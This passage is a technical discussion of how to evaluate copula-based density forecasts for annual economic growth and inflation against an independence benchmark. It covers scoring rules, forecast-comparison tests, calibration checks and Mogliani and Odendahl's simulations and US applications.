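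The two forecasts should differ only in R. Both need the same quarterly densities, evaluation years and random numbers. R should come only from PITs available at the forecast origin, because estimating it on the full sample would favor the copula forecast by using later data.

### Scores for annual growth

All the scores below are losses, so lower is better. The quantile score evaluates one percentile of the forecast. If q is the forecast's percentile at probability α and y is the outcome,

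QS_α = (1{y < q} − α)(q − y)

where 1{y < q} is 1 if the outcome falls below q and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, each percentage point by which growth falls short of q costs 0.9, and each point by which it exceeds q costs 0.1.

The CRPS averages the quantile score over all percentiles and doubles it:

CRPS = 2 ∫ QS_α dα = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The first integral runs from 0 to 1, the second runs over all values of growth, and F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. The CRPS has the same units as the variable and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

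The quantile-weighted CRPS puts a weight v(α) inside the first integral. A common choice for studying both tails is v(α) = (2α − 1)², which is 0 at the median and 0.64 at the 10th and 90th percentiles. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) prefers weights on outcomes, because quantile weights emphasise part of the forecast distribution rather than a particular event. A finance ministry worried about negative growth could therefore weight values of x below zero in the second integral.

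The log score uses only the forecast density f at the outcome:

LogS = −log f(y)

With simulated paths, the CRPS needs no density, since the forecaster can compute it from M draws x₁, …, x_M of annual growth:

CRPS ≈ (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − [1/(2M(M − 1))] Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The second sum runs over all pairs i and j. *STIPP* (2026), a paper on weather forecasts, uses this "fair" version, which removes a bias that depends on the number of draws. Many programs divide by M² instead of M(M − 1), which penalises wide forecasts slightly. In the example below, the penalty from using 10 draws is larger than the copula's advantage, but the penalty from using 10,000 is negligible.

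### A 30% error in spread

In the autoregression with ρ = 0.5, the correct density for growth over four quarters has a standard deviation of 3.135, and the benchmark density has one of 2.21. Both have the right mean. The table gives their expected scores and those of a third forecaster, who ignores recent data and issues the long-run distribution of four-quarter growth, which has a standard deviation of 3.317.

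| Score | Correct density | Benchmark | Long-run distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.769 | 1.813 | 1.871 |
| Quantile-weighted CRPS, tails | 0.383 | 0.407 | 0.405 |
| 10% quantile score | 0.550 | 0.596 | 0.582 |
| Log score | 2.562 | 2.717 | 2.618 |

The correct density improves on the benchmark by 2.5% in the CRPS, 6.0% in the quantile-weighted CRPS and 7.7% in the 10% quantile score. The log scores differ by 0.16. A percentage would not be meaningful for the log score because it would depend on the units, since changing them adds the same constant to both scores.

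The benchmark's CRPS loss is only 2.5%, even though its variance is half what it should be. Most of the CRPS measures how far growth lands from the centre of the forecast, which no forecaster can avoid. A forecast of the mean alone, with no uncertainty, would score 2.50, and the benchmark's loss is 6% of the gap between that score and the best possible one. For small errors in the standard deviation, the loss also grows with the square of the error. A standard deviation that is 10% too low raises the CRPS by about 0.26%, and one that is 30% too low raises it by about 2.6%. A bias in the mean of only 0.22 standard deviations would raise the CRPS as much as the benchmark's error in spread does.

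The log score is more sensitive than the CRPS to growth outcomes in the tail. If growth is 6 points below the mean, the benchmark's CRPS is 4.76 against 4.30 for the correct density, while its log score is 5.39 against 3.89. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that the log score heavily penalizes a very low density at the outcome, however close the rest of the forecast was. If the density there is zero, the score is infinite. The benchmark for US inflation assigned zero probability to the actual outcomes in 2001 and 2011, and either year alone would decide a comparison by log score. This is a good reason to prefer the CRPS and its variants for simulated annual densities with bounded tails.

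Counting the years in which each forecast scores better would favour the benchmark, even though its density is too narrow. A narrow density does better whenever growth lands near the centre, so in this example the benchmark has the better CRPS in 52% of years, the better log score in 59% and the better 10% quantile score in 83%. The correct density makes up the difference in a few extreme years. Comparing scores only in crisis years would be just as misleading, since a wider forecast almost always does better in those, even if it is far too wide.

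The scores can also rank two imperfect forecasts differently. The benchmark beats the long-run distribution on the CRPS but loses to it on the other three scores. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements persist even with unlimited data, so a forecaster should choose the score that suits the decision at hand before seeing the results. The lower-tail scores suit decisions about downside risk to growth.

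Comparing forecasts that share the same marginals isolates the effect of R, but it doesn't necessarily show which R is right. If every quarterly density is 40% too wide, independent draws give the four-quarter sum a standard deviation of 3.10, close to the correct 3.135, because ignoring the correlation between quarters offsets the excess width. The copula with the correct R gives 4.39, and its CRPS is 3% worse than the best possible. This could happen with survey densities, which have tended to be too wide, so the calibration checks on the marginals need to come before the comparison.

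### Scores for whole paths

Some users need the probability of a recession or simulated paths for a stress test. For them, the annual score leaves out too much. The energy score extends the CRPS to paths by replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the actual path, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences over the horizons. The energy score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true joint distribution gets the best expected score.

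The energy score is nevertheless a poor tool for this comparison because it responds weakly to errors in dependence. For the four quarters with ρ = 0.5, the correct joint density has an expected energy score of 1.445, only 0.8% better than the benchmark's 1.457. Pic and colleagues cite several studies that found the same weak response, and report that the energy score discriminates less well as the number of dimensions grows. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest diagnosing bad dependence from a low CRPS combined with a high energy score, but a forecaster could easily miss a difference of 0.8%.

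The variogram score compares the expected and actual gaps between pairs of horizons:

VS = Σ wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ)²

The sum runs over pairs i < j, the weights wᵢⱼ are nonnegative, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. According to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), Scheuerer and Hamill, who invented the score, reasoned that a path score should concentrate on dependence because other scores already cover the marginals. With p = 0.5 and equal weights, the correct joint density improves on the benchmark by 8.1% in the same example, ten times the gain in the energy score. Independent draws zigzag too much from quarter to quarter, and the variogram score detects this.

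The variogram score also has weaknesses. It ignores an error that is the same at every horizon, such as a forecast that is 1 point too high throughout. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that it is not strictly proper, because it depends on only one feature of the gap between each pair of quarters. A wrong spread can also look like wrong dependence, since strongly related quarters and narrow marginals both produce small gaps. The two forecasts compared here share the same marginals, which prevents this confusion as long as those marginals are right. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, propose scores that combine the CRPS of the marginals with a separate score of the copula, and these were much more sensitive to wrong correlations than the energy score.

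The log score of a path is the sum of the marginal log densities and the copula's log density. The marginal terms are the same for both forecasts, so the copula's advantage over the benchmark is the Gaussian copula's log density at the PITs. Maximum likelihood estimation maximizes the sum of this same term over the rows of the PIT table. A forecaster can compute the advantage for every past origin without simulation, provided R comes from earlier rows and no PIT is exactly 0 or 1. The expected advantage in the example is 0.39, against 0.16 when only four-quarter growth is scored.

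### The Giacomini-White test

A lower average score over a few years could be luck. To check this, a forecaster can subtract the copula's score from the benchmark's in each period and test whether the average difference d̄ is zero:

t = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + … + w_qγ_q)

Here n is the number of scored forecasts, γₖ is the covariance between score differences k periods apart, and the weights w shrink towards zero as k grows. A test statistic above 1.96 in absolute value rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level when n is large. Diebold and Mariano introduced this kind of test in 1995.

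Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test a null hypothesis about the forecasts as issued, including the noise in their estimated parameters. The older literature compared models at their true parameter values. In a draft, Giacomini and White (2003) wrote that this older framework may not help someone choose which method to use in future.

The Giacomini-White test suits this comparison because the benchmark is the copula with its correlation matrix R set to the identity matrix. If the quarters were independent, the two forecasts would be identical at the true parameters, and any difference in scores would come from estimating R. The test includes this estimation noise in the comparison, so the copula forecast would be less accurate than the benchmark. The null of equal accuracy holds only if the true dependence is just strong enough to make up for the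 noise. Rejecting it in the copula's favour therefore means that estimating R improved the forecasts with a training sample of that length.

The original paper also has a conditional version, which tests whether anything known in advance predicts which forecast will do better. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) formulates this as a regression of the score difference on past information, which reduces to the Diebold-Mariano test when the only regressor is a constant. The conditional test could in principle show that the copula helps mainly when financial stress is high. However, in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (2020), Zhu and Timmermann show that the conditional null is essentially never true when forecasters estimate parameters on a rolling window. With squared errors, the expected outcome would have to lie exactly halfway between the two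 forecasts in every period, so the economy would have to respond to the forecasters' estimation errors. Mogliani and Odendahl use the unconditional version, which avoids this problem.

Serial correlation also affects the unconditional test. In Zhu and Timmermann's simulations with skewed errors, 100 forecasts and a very short estimation window, a test that ignored serial correlation rejected a true null 26% of the time instead of 5%. The standard correction reduced this only to 20%. Splitting the score differences into two blocks and running a t-test on the block averages lowered the rate to 6%, but with two blocks the critical value is 12.7, so only a very large and consistent advantage would be significant.

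### How many outcomes a test needs

*Density forecast transformations* has 37 annual outcomes for US inflation but only 14 for US GDP growth, which it describes as too few for formal tests. The table shows what samples of these sizes can detect in the four-quarter example, assuming the copula forecaster knows the true R and the outcomes do not overlap.

| Score | Average t-statistic, 14 outcomes | 37 outcomes | Outcomes for an 80% chance of rejecting at 5% |
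|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.7 | 1.2 | about 200 |
| 10% quantile score | 0.4 | 0.7 | about 550 |
| Log score, four-quarter growth | 0.8 | 1.3 | about 165 |
| Log score, whole path | 1.6 | 2.6 | about 40 |

The 10% quantile score shows the largest percentage gain of the three scores for four-quarter growth. It also needs the longest sample, because its average depends on the few years in which growth falls into the lower tail. With 14 outcomes, only two or three would favour the correct density, and a single recession could easily produce a gain of 20% or more in this score.

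These sample sizes are for ρ = 0.5. Forecasts of year-on-year inflation over twelve months have much stronger dependence, which makes the benchmark's error larger and easier to detect. The path score does best because it uses all six correlations, while annual growth combines them into one number. But it is a broader test, and could reward a copula for getting dependence right in ways that hardly affect annual growth.

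Scoring four-quarter growth every quarter rather than once a year gives four times as many outcomes, but neighbouring outcomes share shocks from up to three quarters. For the log score with ρ = 0.5, 56 overlapping outcomes are equivalent to about 21 non-overlapping ones, compared with 14 from scoring once a year. A test treating all 56 as independent would reject a true null about 23% of the time. Calendar-year growth has only one outcome a year, and even then forecasts two or three years ahead overlap. Mogliani and Odendahl's simulations set q to the horizon in years minus one to account for this overlap.

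An average score difference can also hide changes over time. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) notes that the test loses power when the forecasts differ in only part of the sample, and describes an alternative by Giacomini and Rossi that computes the statistic over a moving window. With 14 outcomes, each window would contain only a few, so a plot of the cumulative score difference is about as informative.

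### Testing the annual PITs

A score comparison shows which forecast did better, but both could still be badly calibrated. The annual PITs are used to check calibration. For each year, the forecaster computes the share of simulated annual growth rates at or below the outcome, then checks whether these shares look uniform. The distribution of the benchmark's shares should be U-shaped, with too many outcomes in both tails.

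Mogliani and Odendahl apply the Rossi-Sekhposyan test, but few annual samples are long enough for it. With 14 independent PITs, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the actual and expected shares of PITs exceeds about 36 percentage points. In the four-quarter example, the benchmark's true gap is at most 8 points, and the threshold would fall that far only with about 260 years of data. Passing the test with a dozen outcomes is therefore almost no evidence of calibration.

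A test aimed only at the spread does much better. If the annual densities are correct, the sum of 14 squared independent normal scores averages 14 and exceeds 26.1 only 2.5% of the time. For the benchmark in the example, the sum would exceed 26.1 about half the time. The forecaster can no longer detect other faults, such as skewness in the wrong direction, and still cannot tell why the densities are too narrow, because overly narrow quarterly densities would produce the same result as missing dependence.

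### Calibrated but inefficient forecasts

The long-run distribution in the table of expected scores has perfectly uniform PITs but a worse CRPS than the badly calibrated benchmark. It gives the same forecast after a boom and after a slump, so its PITs are uniform only when pooled across good and bad starting points. Separate PIT histograms for forecasts made after strong and after weak growth would tilt in opposite directions.

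Waghmare and Ziegel describe a way to split an expected score that makes the difference explicit:

expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of the long-run distribution, and discrimination is the gain from issuing different forecasts in different circumstances. In the example, the uncertainty component of the CRPS is 1.871. The correct density and the benchmark both gain 0.102 from discrimination because both use the latest growth figure. The benchmark loses 0.045 to miscalibration, which is the most the copula can recover here. Any further improvement has to come from better quarterly forecasts.

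Mogliani and Odendahl found the same pattern when they compared the copula with a regression that forecasts annual growth directly from past annual growth. The uniformity test's rejection rate was even closer to the nominal 5% for the regression's densities than for the copula's. But the regression's scores were clearly worse one year ahead, because a regression on annual data makes poor use of the latest quarters.

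## When the copula forecast beats the independence benchmark

The exact formulas for a first-order autoregression suggest that the copula should help most when growth is persistent, when the target combines many horizons, and when the score concentrates on the tails. These formulas assume that the forecaster knows the correlations and has the right quarterly densities. *Density forecast transformations* drops both assumptions, first in a simulation and then in three applications to US data.

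### The main simulation

In the simulation, quarterly growth Y depends on its own last value and on a predictor X:

Yₜ = 0.2 + θ₁Yₜ₋₁ + 0.5Xₜ₋₁ + ε₁ₜ

Xₜ = 0.5Xₜ₋₁ + ε₂ₜ

The shocks ε₁ and ε₂ have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3. Mogliani and Odendahl vary the persistence of growth by setting θ₁ to 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7. X is also persistent, which raises the correlation between growth in neighbouring quarters slightly above θ₁, to 0.16, 0.45 and 0.74 in the three cases.

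The shock ε₁ follows a normal distribution, a skew-normal distribution that leans towards bad outcomes, or a skew-t distribution that leans the same way and has fatter tails. The forecaster's model is wrong in every case because it leaves out X. With normal shocks, the forecaster regresses growth h quarters ahead on current growth and issues a normal density. With the other two, the forecaster fits quantile regressions at five percentiles and smooths them with a skew-t curve.

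Each regression uses a rolling window of 200 quarters, and R is estimated from 50 quarters of PITs. The forecasts reach 12 quarters ahead, enough for annual-average growth in each of the next three years. The forecaster makes these annual forecasts every fourth quarter, 50 times in all, and Mogliani and Odendahl repeat the whole exercise 500 times. To save computing time, they estimate R only once per repetition, so the forecaster never uses the PITs that accumulate over the 200 quarters of the evaluation. A real forecaster who updated R should do slightly better.

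The 2025 paper shows the results in charts. The numbers below come from an earlier version, the April 2024 slides of *Density forecast transformations*, and are for normal shocks. Each entry is the copula's score divided by the benchmark's, so a value below 1 means the copula did better.

| θ₁ | Score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | CRPS | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | Quantile-weighted CRPS | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
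| 0.4 | CRPS | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | Quantile-weighted CRPS | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | CRPS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | Quantile-weighted CRPS | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With skewed shocks, no entry changes by more than 0.01. For the two higher values of θ₁, the 2025 paper reports gains of about 3 to 7% in the CRPS and 5 to 15% in the quantile-weighted CRPS, close to the earlier figures. Its results for year-on-year growth are very similar.

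**Persistence.** The gain depends mainly on θ₁. Chahad and colleagues report the same pattern in their own additional simulations but give no figures. For this process with normal shocks, the first-year CRPS ratio for a forecaster with no estimation error can be calculated exactly. It is 0.964 for θ₁ = 0.7, 0.983 for 0.4 and 0.997 for 0.1, compared with simulated ratios of 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00. Working from limited data therefore reduced the copula's advantage by about one percentage point at most.

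At θ₁ = 0.1, modelling the dependence offers almost no advantage, because the errors one and two quarters ahead have a true correlation of only 0.15. An estimate of that correlation from 50 independent rows has a standard error of 0.14. With normal shocks, the copula forecast does slightly worse than the independence benchmark in the second and third years, by about 1% in the quantile-weighted CRPS and 0.03 in the log score. Mogliani and Odendahl attribute this to error in estimating the copula parameters.

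Ignoring strong correlations at θ₁ = 0.7 raised the quantile-weighted CRPS by 10 to 19%, while estimating correlations that hardly matter raised it by about 1%. With 50 quarters of PITs, a forecaster who is unsure how persistent growth is should therefore lean towards using the copula.

At θ₁ = 0.7, the copula forecast's gain in the quantile-weighted CRPS rises from 9% in the first year to 15% in the second, then barely changes. As in the exact example, first-year growth puts the least weight on the later, more strongly correlated quarters. Second-year and third-year growth weight their seven forecasts identically, and the correlations between neighbouring errors have nearly stopped rising by the third year.

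The gains in the quantile-weighted CRPS, which emphasizes the tails, are roughly two and a half to four times the gains in the unweighted CRPS, as the formulas imply for two densities that differ only in their spread.

### How often the tests reject each forecast

The slides also report two kinds of test at the 5% level. The uniformity test checks whether the annual PITs are uniform. The equal-accuracy test compares each forecast with the optimal one, which requires knowing the true process and its parameters. The next table gives the percentage of simulation runs in which each test rejects, again with normal shocks. The equal-accuracy columns use the quantile-weighted CRPS.

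| θ₁ | Method | Uniformity, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Equal accuracy, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Copula | 6 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.7 | Benchmark | 49 | 77 | 74 | 43 | 73 | 68 |
| 0.4 | Copula | 8 | 12 | 13 | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.4 | Benchmark | 24 | 40 | 38 | 30 | 35 | 36 |
| 0.1 | Copula | 7 | 14 | 15 | 29 | 18 | 17 |
| 0.1 | Benchmark | 8 | 10 | 11 | 26 | 12 | 11 |

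At θ₁ = 0.7, the uniformity test rejects the benchmark in 49 to 77% of runs and the copula forecast in 6 to 12%. The copula's rejection rate is above 5% in the later years, but so is the benchmark's at θ₁ = 0.1, where ignoring dependence does little harm. Some of the excess over 5% must therefore come from the test or from the quarterly densities.

Both methods do poorly in the first-year equal-accuracy tests at θ₁ = 0.1, with rejection rates of 29% and 26%. The optimal forecast uses X, which the forecaster's model omits, and the omission adds about 12% to the error variance one quarter ahead. No copula can make up for information missing from the quarterly densities. This disadvantage fades in later years because today's X is only weakly related to growth two years from now.

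Tests that use the ordinary CRPS have less power against the benchmark. At θ₁ = 0.7, they reject it in 34 to 44% of runs, compared with 43 to 73% for tests that use the quantile-weighted CRPS. A forecaster who uses only the ordinary CRPS could easily conclude that dependence makes no difference.

Mogliani and Odendahl conclude that the copula forecast is often indistinguishable from the optimal one, even with skewed shocks, for which the Gaussian copula may be the wrong choice. This result is reassuring about skewness, but the simulation is a fairly mild test because shocks always feed into later quarters in the same proportions, so the dependence between horizons is the same in booms and slumps.

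The conclusion of the 2025 paper contradicts this by stating that the method beats the benchmark whenever the serial correlation across horizons "is close to zero", and the December 2024 version of *Density forecast transformations* has the same sentence. The slides conclude the opposite, that the copula beats the benchmark unless the correlation is extremely low. The tables support the slides, so the sentence in the paper is evidently missing a "not".

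### The determinant of R as a summary of dependence

A forecaster with real data does not know θ₁, so Mogliani and Odendahl suggest judging the dependence from det(R), the determinant of the estimated correlation matrix, which falls from 1 towards 0 as dependence grows.

The determinant is the product, across horizons, of the share of each normal score's variance that the scores at earlier horizons leave unexplained. In the four-quarter example with ρ = 0.5, the shares are 1, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.75, and their product is 0.46. The copula's expected advantage over the benchmark in the log score for the whole path is half the negative logarithm of the determinant, which is 0.39 in this example, as found earlier.

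To see how the gains vary with the determinant, Mogliani and Odendahl ran their simulation another 1,000 times with normal shocks. In each run they drew the coefficient on X, the persistence of X and θ₁ at random between −0.9 and 0.9, and the standard deviation of the shocks to X between 0.3 and 0.7. They used 500 quarters for the regressions and another 500 for the PITs to keep sampling error small. They scored 400 annual forecasts per run, then sorted the runs by determinant into bins of width 0.1.

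The average gains in the quantile-weighted CRPS and the 10% quantile score are large when the determinant is low, and some runs gain far more than the average. They remain substantial at middling values and tend to disappear as the determinant approaches 1. For a sum of four quarters in a first-order autoregression, the formulas give comparable figures:

| ρ | det(R), four horizons | CRPS gain | 10% quantile score gain |
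|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 4.5% | 13.3% |

Three cautions apply to anyone using the determinant to decide whether the copula is worth the trouble.

The determinant falls as the number of horizons grows, even if persistence stays the same, because each added horizon multiplies it by another unexplained share. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.46 for four horizons and 0.05 for twelve. Similar determinants can therefore go with different gains. A determinant of about 0.13 for four horizons goes with ρ = 0.8 and a 13% gain in the 10% quantile score, while 0.15 for twelve horizons goes with ρ = 0.4 and a 9% gain. Taking the cube root for four horizons, or the eleventh root for twelve, gives an average unexplained share that is easier to compare. With ρ = 0.5 this average is 0.77 for four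 horizons and 0.76 for twelve.

The second is the short-sample bias described earlier. Because of it, an estimate of 0.88 from 50 rows and four horizons could come from either ρ = 0.2 or no dependence. The simulation avoided this by using 500 rows, or 125 years of quarterly forecasts.

The determinant does not distinguish positive from negative dependence. It is also 0.46 for ρ = −0.5, although the copula then narrows the annual density instead of widening it. The signs of the correlations in R show which case applies.

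### The three applications

The applications in *Density forecast transformations* compare the copula with the independence benchmark on US data. The table gives the reduction in each score.

| Target | Forecasts scored | CRPS | Quantile-weighted CRPS | 10% quantile score | Formal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative quarterly growth, many monthly series | 1,300 exercises of up to 59 quarters each | up to about 5% | up to about 10% | not reported | majority reject equal accuracy |
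| Annual-average inflation, 1986–2022 | 37 | 9% | 21% | 28% | significant at 1% |
| Annual-average GDP growth, 2002–2015 | 14 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 25% | none |

The copula has the lower average score in all three, but the results differ in how much they add to what the formulas already imply.

All three use revised data, which can make past forecasts look more accurate than they were but can also hide some of the dependence between horizons. It is therefore hard to tell whether revised data favor the copula forecast or the independence benchmark.

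### Quarterly forecasts from 101 monthly series

The first application uses FRED-MD, a database of monthly US series compiled by McCracken and Ng. Mogliani and Odendahl keep 101 series in five groups, including employment, prices, and interest rates and asset prices. They randomly draw 650 pairs, each with series from two different groups, and forecast each series from its own past and its partner's, which gives 1,300 exercises.

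A separate regression for each horizon, up to 12 months, gives a density for cumulative growth since the forecast origin. The copula or the benchmark then turns the monthly densities into densities for quarterly averages. The training sample covers about five years of PITs. The 2025 paper gives the sample's dates as 1995 to 2004, but only the slides' dates, 2000 to 2004, match that length. The evaluation runs from 2005 to 2019, and the results are nearly the same whether the estimation data start in 1974 or 1984.

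In most of the exercises, the test rejects equal accuracy in the copula's favour. The 2025 paper reports rejection rates of "0.6-0.8%" for the quantile-weighted CRPS, which would be far below the 5% expected by chance. The slides report the corresponding rates as shares between 0.60 and 0.75, so the correct range for the paper must be 60 to 80%.

The independence benchmark sometimes beat the copula forecast. One quarter ahead, with four lags and the CRPS as the score, the two-sided test in the slides rejects in 50% of exercises and the one-sided test in 44%. The gap implies that the benchmark was significantly better in at least 6% of exercises. At longer horizons the gap nearly disappears.

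These gains are hard to interpret mainly because the forecasts are for cumulative growth, which is dependent across horizons by construction. Suppose monthly growth has no momentum, so that each month brings an independent shock of equal variance. The error in cumulative growth 11 months ahead is the sum of 11 shocks, and the error 12 months ahead is the same sum plus one more. Their correlation is √(11/12), or 0.96. For any two horizons j < h, the correlation is √(j/h).

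The gain from modelling this mechanical dependence has an exact formula. The next table compares its values with the average ratios across 1,000 regressions with four lags, taken from the 2024 slides of *Density forecast transformations*. The formula assumes normal densities and a forecast made with data for the first month of a quarter, so the first target is the current quarter's average, with two months still unknown.

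| Target quarter | CRPS ratio, slides | CRPS ratio, growth without momentum | Quantile-weighted CRPS ratio, slides | Quantile-weighted CRPS ratio, growth without momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The match is partly luck, because many of the series have momentum and the forecaster has to estimate R from about 50 overlapping rows. Still, it shows that gains of this size don't require persistence in growth. They come from the way the targets accumulate shocks, which a forecaster can work out without data.

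Mogliani and Odendahl acknowledge that defining the forecasts as cumulative growth explains part of the dependence, and note that this definition is common and comes from an earlier study by McCracken and McGillicuddy. A forecaster can therefore expect similar gains with densities for cumulative growth, but not with densities for month-on-month growth, and in that case would need to look at the persistence of the series.

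For cumulative growth, the result also suggests filling R with √(j/h) instead of estimating it. This requires no past forecasts and should capture most of the gain for series with little momentum. None of the three applications tests this or any other simple form of dependence, so they show that the copula beats independence, but not that the estimated correlations are better than a reasonable guess.

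The 1,300 exercises provide less evidence than 1,300 independent exercises would, because they reuse 101 series over the same 15 years. Each series is the target about 13 times on average, and every exercise includes the same recession. The data also end in December 2019, so they exclude the pandemic, when many monthly series collapsed and rebounded within a few months. That episode would have been the hardest test for correlations estimated on calmer years.

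### Annual inflation from year-on-year rates

The inflation application is closer to what a central bank does. Mogliani and Odendahl forecast year-on-year US consumer price inflation for each of the next 12 months, then convert the 12 densities into one for the calendar year's average. The quantile regressions have up to 23 candidate predictors, such as the oil price, housing starts and the unemployment rate, and a lasso penalty sets the coefficients of unhelpful ones to zero.

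The copula improves the CRPS by 9%, the quantile-weighted CRPS by 21%, the score for the 10th percentile by 28% and the score for the 90th by 15%. The equal-accuracy test rejects at the 1% level for every score, a strong result for only 37 annual outcomes.

The copula forecast's advantage over the independence benchmark is less surprising given how the targets overlap. In a forecast made in December, each year-on-year rate for the coming year contains every monthly price change since the forecast origin, so the errors accumulate as they do for cumulative growth. If monthly price changes were independent, the benchmark would give annual-average inflation only 12% of the correct variance, or about a third of the correct standard deviation. Using the correct correlations would then improve the CRPS by 13%, the quantile-weighted CRPS by 29% and the 10% quantile score by about a third.

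The gains in the data are somewhat smaller than these, most likely because the monthly densities contain their own errors, which affect both methods and can't be corrected by any copula. With normal densities, the gains would be equal in both tails, so the gap between 28% and 15% reflects either skewness or the particular surprises of those 37 years.

This is the strongest of the three results because it combines a long evaluation period, a formal test and a target that institutions publish. It shows that drawing the months independently is clearly wrong for year-on-year rates. But independence is an easy benchmark to beat, since few people would argue that inflation in November is unrelated to inflation in December.

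The lack of real-time data probably matters less here than for GDP. Mogliani and Odendahl get similar results with consumer prices that are not seasonally adjusted, which the statistical agency rarely revises. But several of the predictors, such as industrial production and employment, are revised substantially.

### Annual GDP growth from quarterly rates

The third application is the only one whose targets do not overlap, so any dependence between quarters reflects how the economy behaves, as in the main simulation. It uses the quarterly US growth densities from Adrian and co-authors' 2019 paper, which come from quantile regressions on current growth and an index of financial conditions. Mogliani and Odendahl estimate R from the PITs of forecasts for 1993 to 2001 and predict annual-average growth for each year from 2002 to 2015.

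The 2.5% gain in the CRPS is about what theory predicts. In the autoregression with ρ = 0.5, the copula would improve the CRPS for next year's average growth by 2.0%, and the correlations between neighbouring quarters are slightly below the 0.5 to 0.6 that Mogliani and Odendahl estimate. The agreement is encouraging, although a 14-year sample could easily have shown a loss by chance.

The 10% quantile score improves by 25%, four times the 6% that the same formula gives. A single recession can produce a gain of that size in a 14-year sample, and this one includes the deepest US recession since the 1930s. Mogliani and Odendahl describe the result for the Great Recession as anecdotal.

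The quantile-weighted CRPS, which gives extra weight to both tails, supports the same conclusion. It improved by only 2.3%, compared with about 5% in the formula. If the scores for percentiles around the 10th improved by about a quarter, the copula must have done worse than the benchmark at other percentiles, most likely in the upper tail. That would make sense for a period without a boom, when widening the upper tail only added to the loss.

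A finance ministry that cares mainly about bad years can reasonably treat the lower-tail result as evidence for the copula, but not as an estimate of how large the gain will be. For quarterly growth with this degree of dependence, a gain of 5 to 10% is a safer expectation.

### Targets that the evidence does not cover

Every target in these exercises is an average or a sum over several horizons. Mogliani and Odendahl do not score whole paths or the probability of an event that spans several quarters, such as two consecutive quarters of falling output. The formulas imply that dependence matters a good deal for such events, since it roughly doubled the recession probability in the earlier example. But recessions are rare, and their probability depends on the lower tail of each quarterly density as well as on R.

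Ng and Tao (2026), in *Vine Copula VAR*, give a reason not to assume that a copula will improve the forecast. They study dependence between variables, not between horizons, and forecast the probability that US employment and production both contract. They combine a vector autoregression with a vine copula, which builds the dependence among many variables from pairs of variables. Unlike the applications above, theirs uses the data as they stood at each of 231 monthly forecast origins.

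The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Before 2020, the score improved from 0.0495 with three variables to 0.0446 with fourteen, although the improvement narrowly missed significance at the 5% level after an adjustment for multiple comparisons. A forecast that treated the variables as independent had a lower, and therefore better, score than the fitted copula, both before 2020 and from 2020 to 2024.

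Employment and production clearly tend to fall together, so the result does not mean that they are independent. Perhaps the forecast probability was already too high in most months, and positive dependence raised it further. The same could happen with recession probabilities from a copula across horizons. If the quarterly densities put too much weight on negative growth, as survey densities that are too wide would, the correct R exaggerates the probability of two negative quarters in a row even more. Anyone who publishes such probabilities should compare them with the frequency of past recessions before trusting them over the benchmark's.

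## Where constant Gaussian dependence fails, and what can replace it

The comparisons with the independence benchmark all use a Gaussian copula with a fixed R. Mogliani and Odendahl acknowledge that this may misrepresent the dependence. The Gaussian form may be wrong, the correlations may change over time, and the densities at different horizons may be based on different information. Beating the benchmark doesn't show that such faults are harmless, because a copula that captured only half of the dependence would usually beat it too.

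### Joint extremes and the t-copula

Suppose growth next quarter falls below its forecast's 1st percentile. The probability that growth in the following quarter also falls below its 1st percentile depends on the copula. Tail dependence is the limit of this probability as the threshold moves from the 1st percentile towards zero:

lower tail dependence = limit of P(U₂ ≤ u | U₁ ≤ u) as u → 0

U₁ and U₂ are the PITs at the two horizons. Upper tail dependence is the corresponding limit in the upper tail. Patton notes in the working paper *Modelling Asymmetric Exchange Rate Dependence* (2005, published 2006) that both limits are zero for a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1. Under such a copula, a forecaster can learn almost nothing from a sufficiently disastrous quarter about whether the next will be equally disastrous.

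The usual replacement is the Student-t copula, which takes its dependence from the multivariate t distribution. It has a correlation matrix R and one extra parameter, the degrees of freedom ν. The documentation of an R copula package on Quantargo gives its tail dependence as

2 t_ν₊₁(−√(ν + 1) × √((1 − r)/(1 + r)))

where t_ν₊₁ is the distribution function of a t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With r = 0.5, tail dependence is 0.25 for ν = 4 and 0.08 for ν = 10, and it approaches zero as ν grows and the copula becomes Gaussian.

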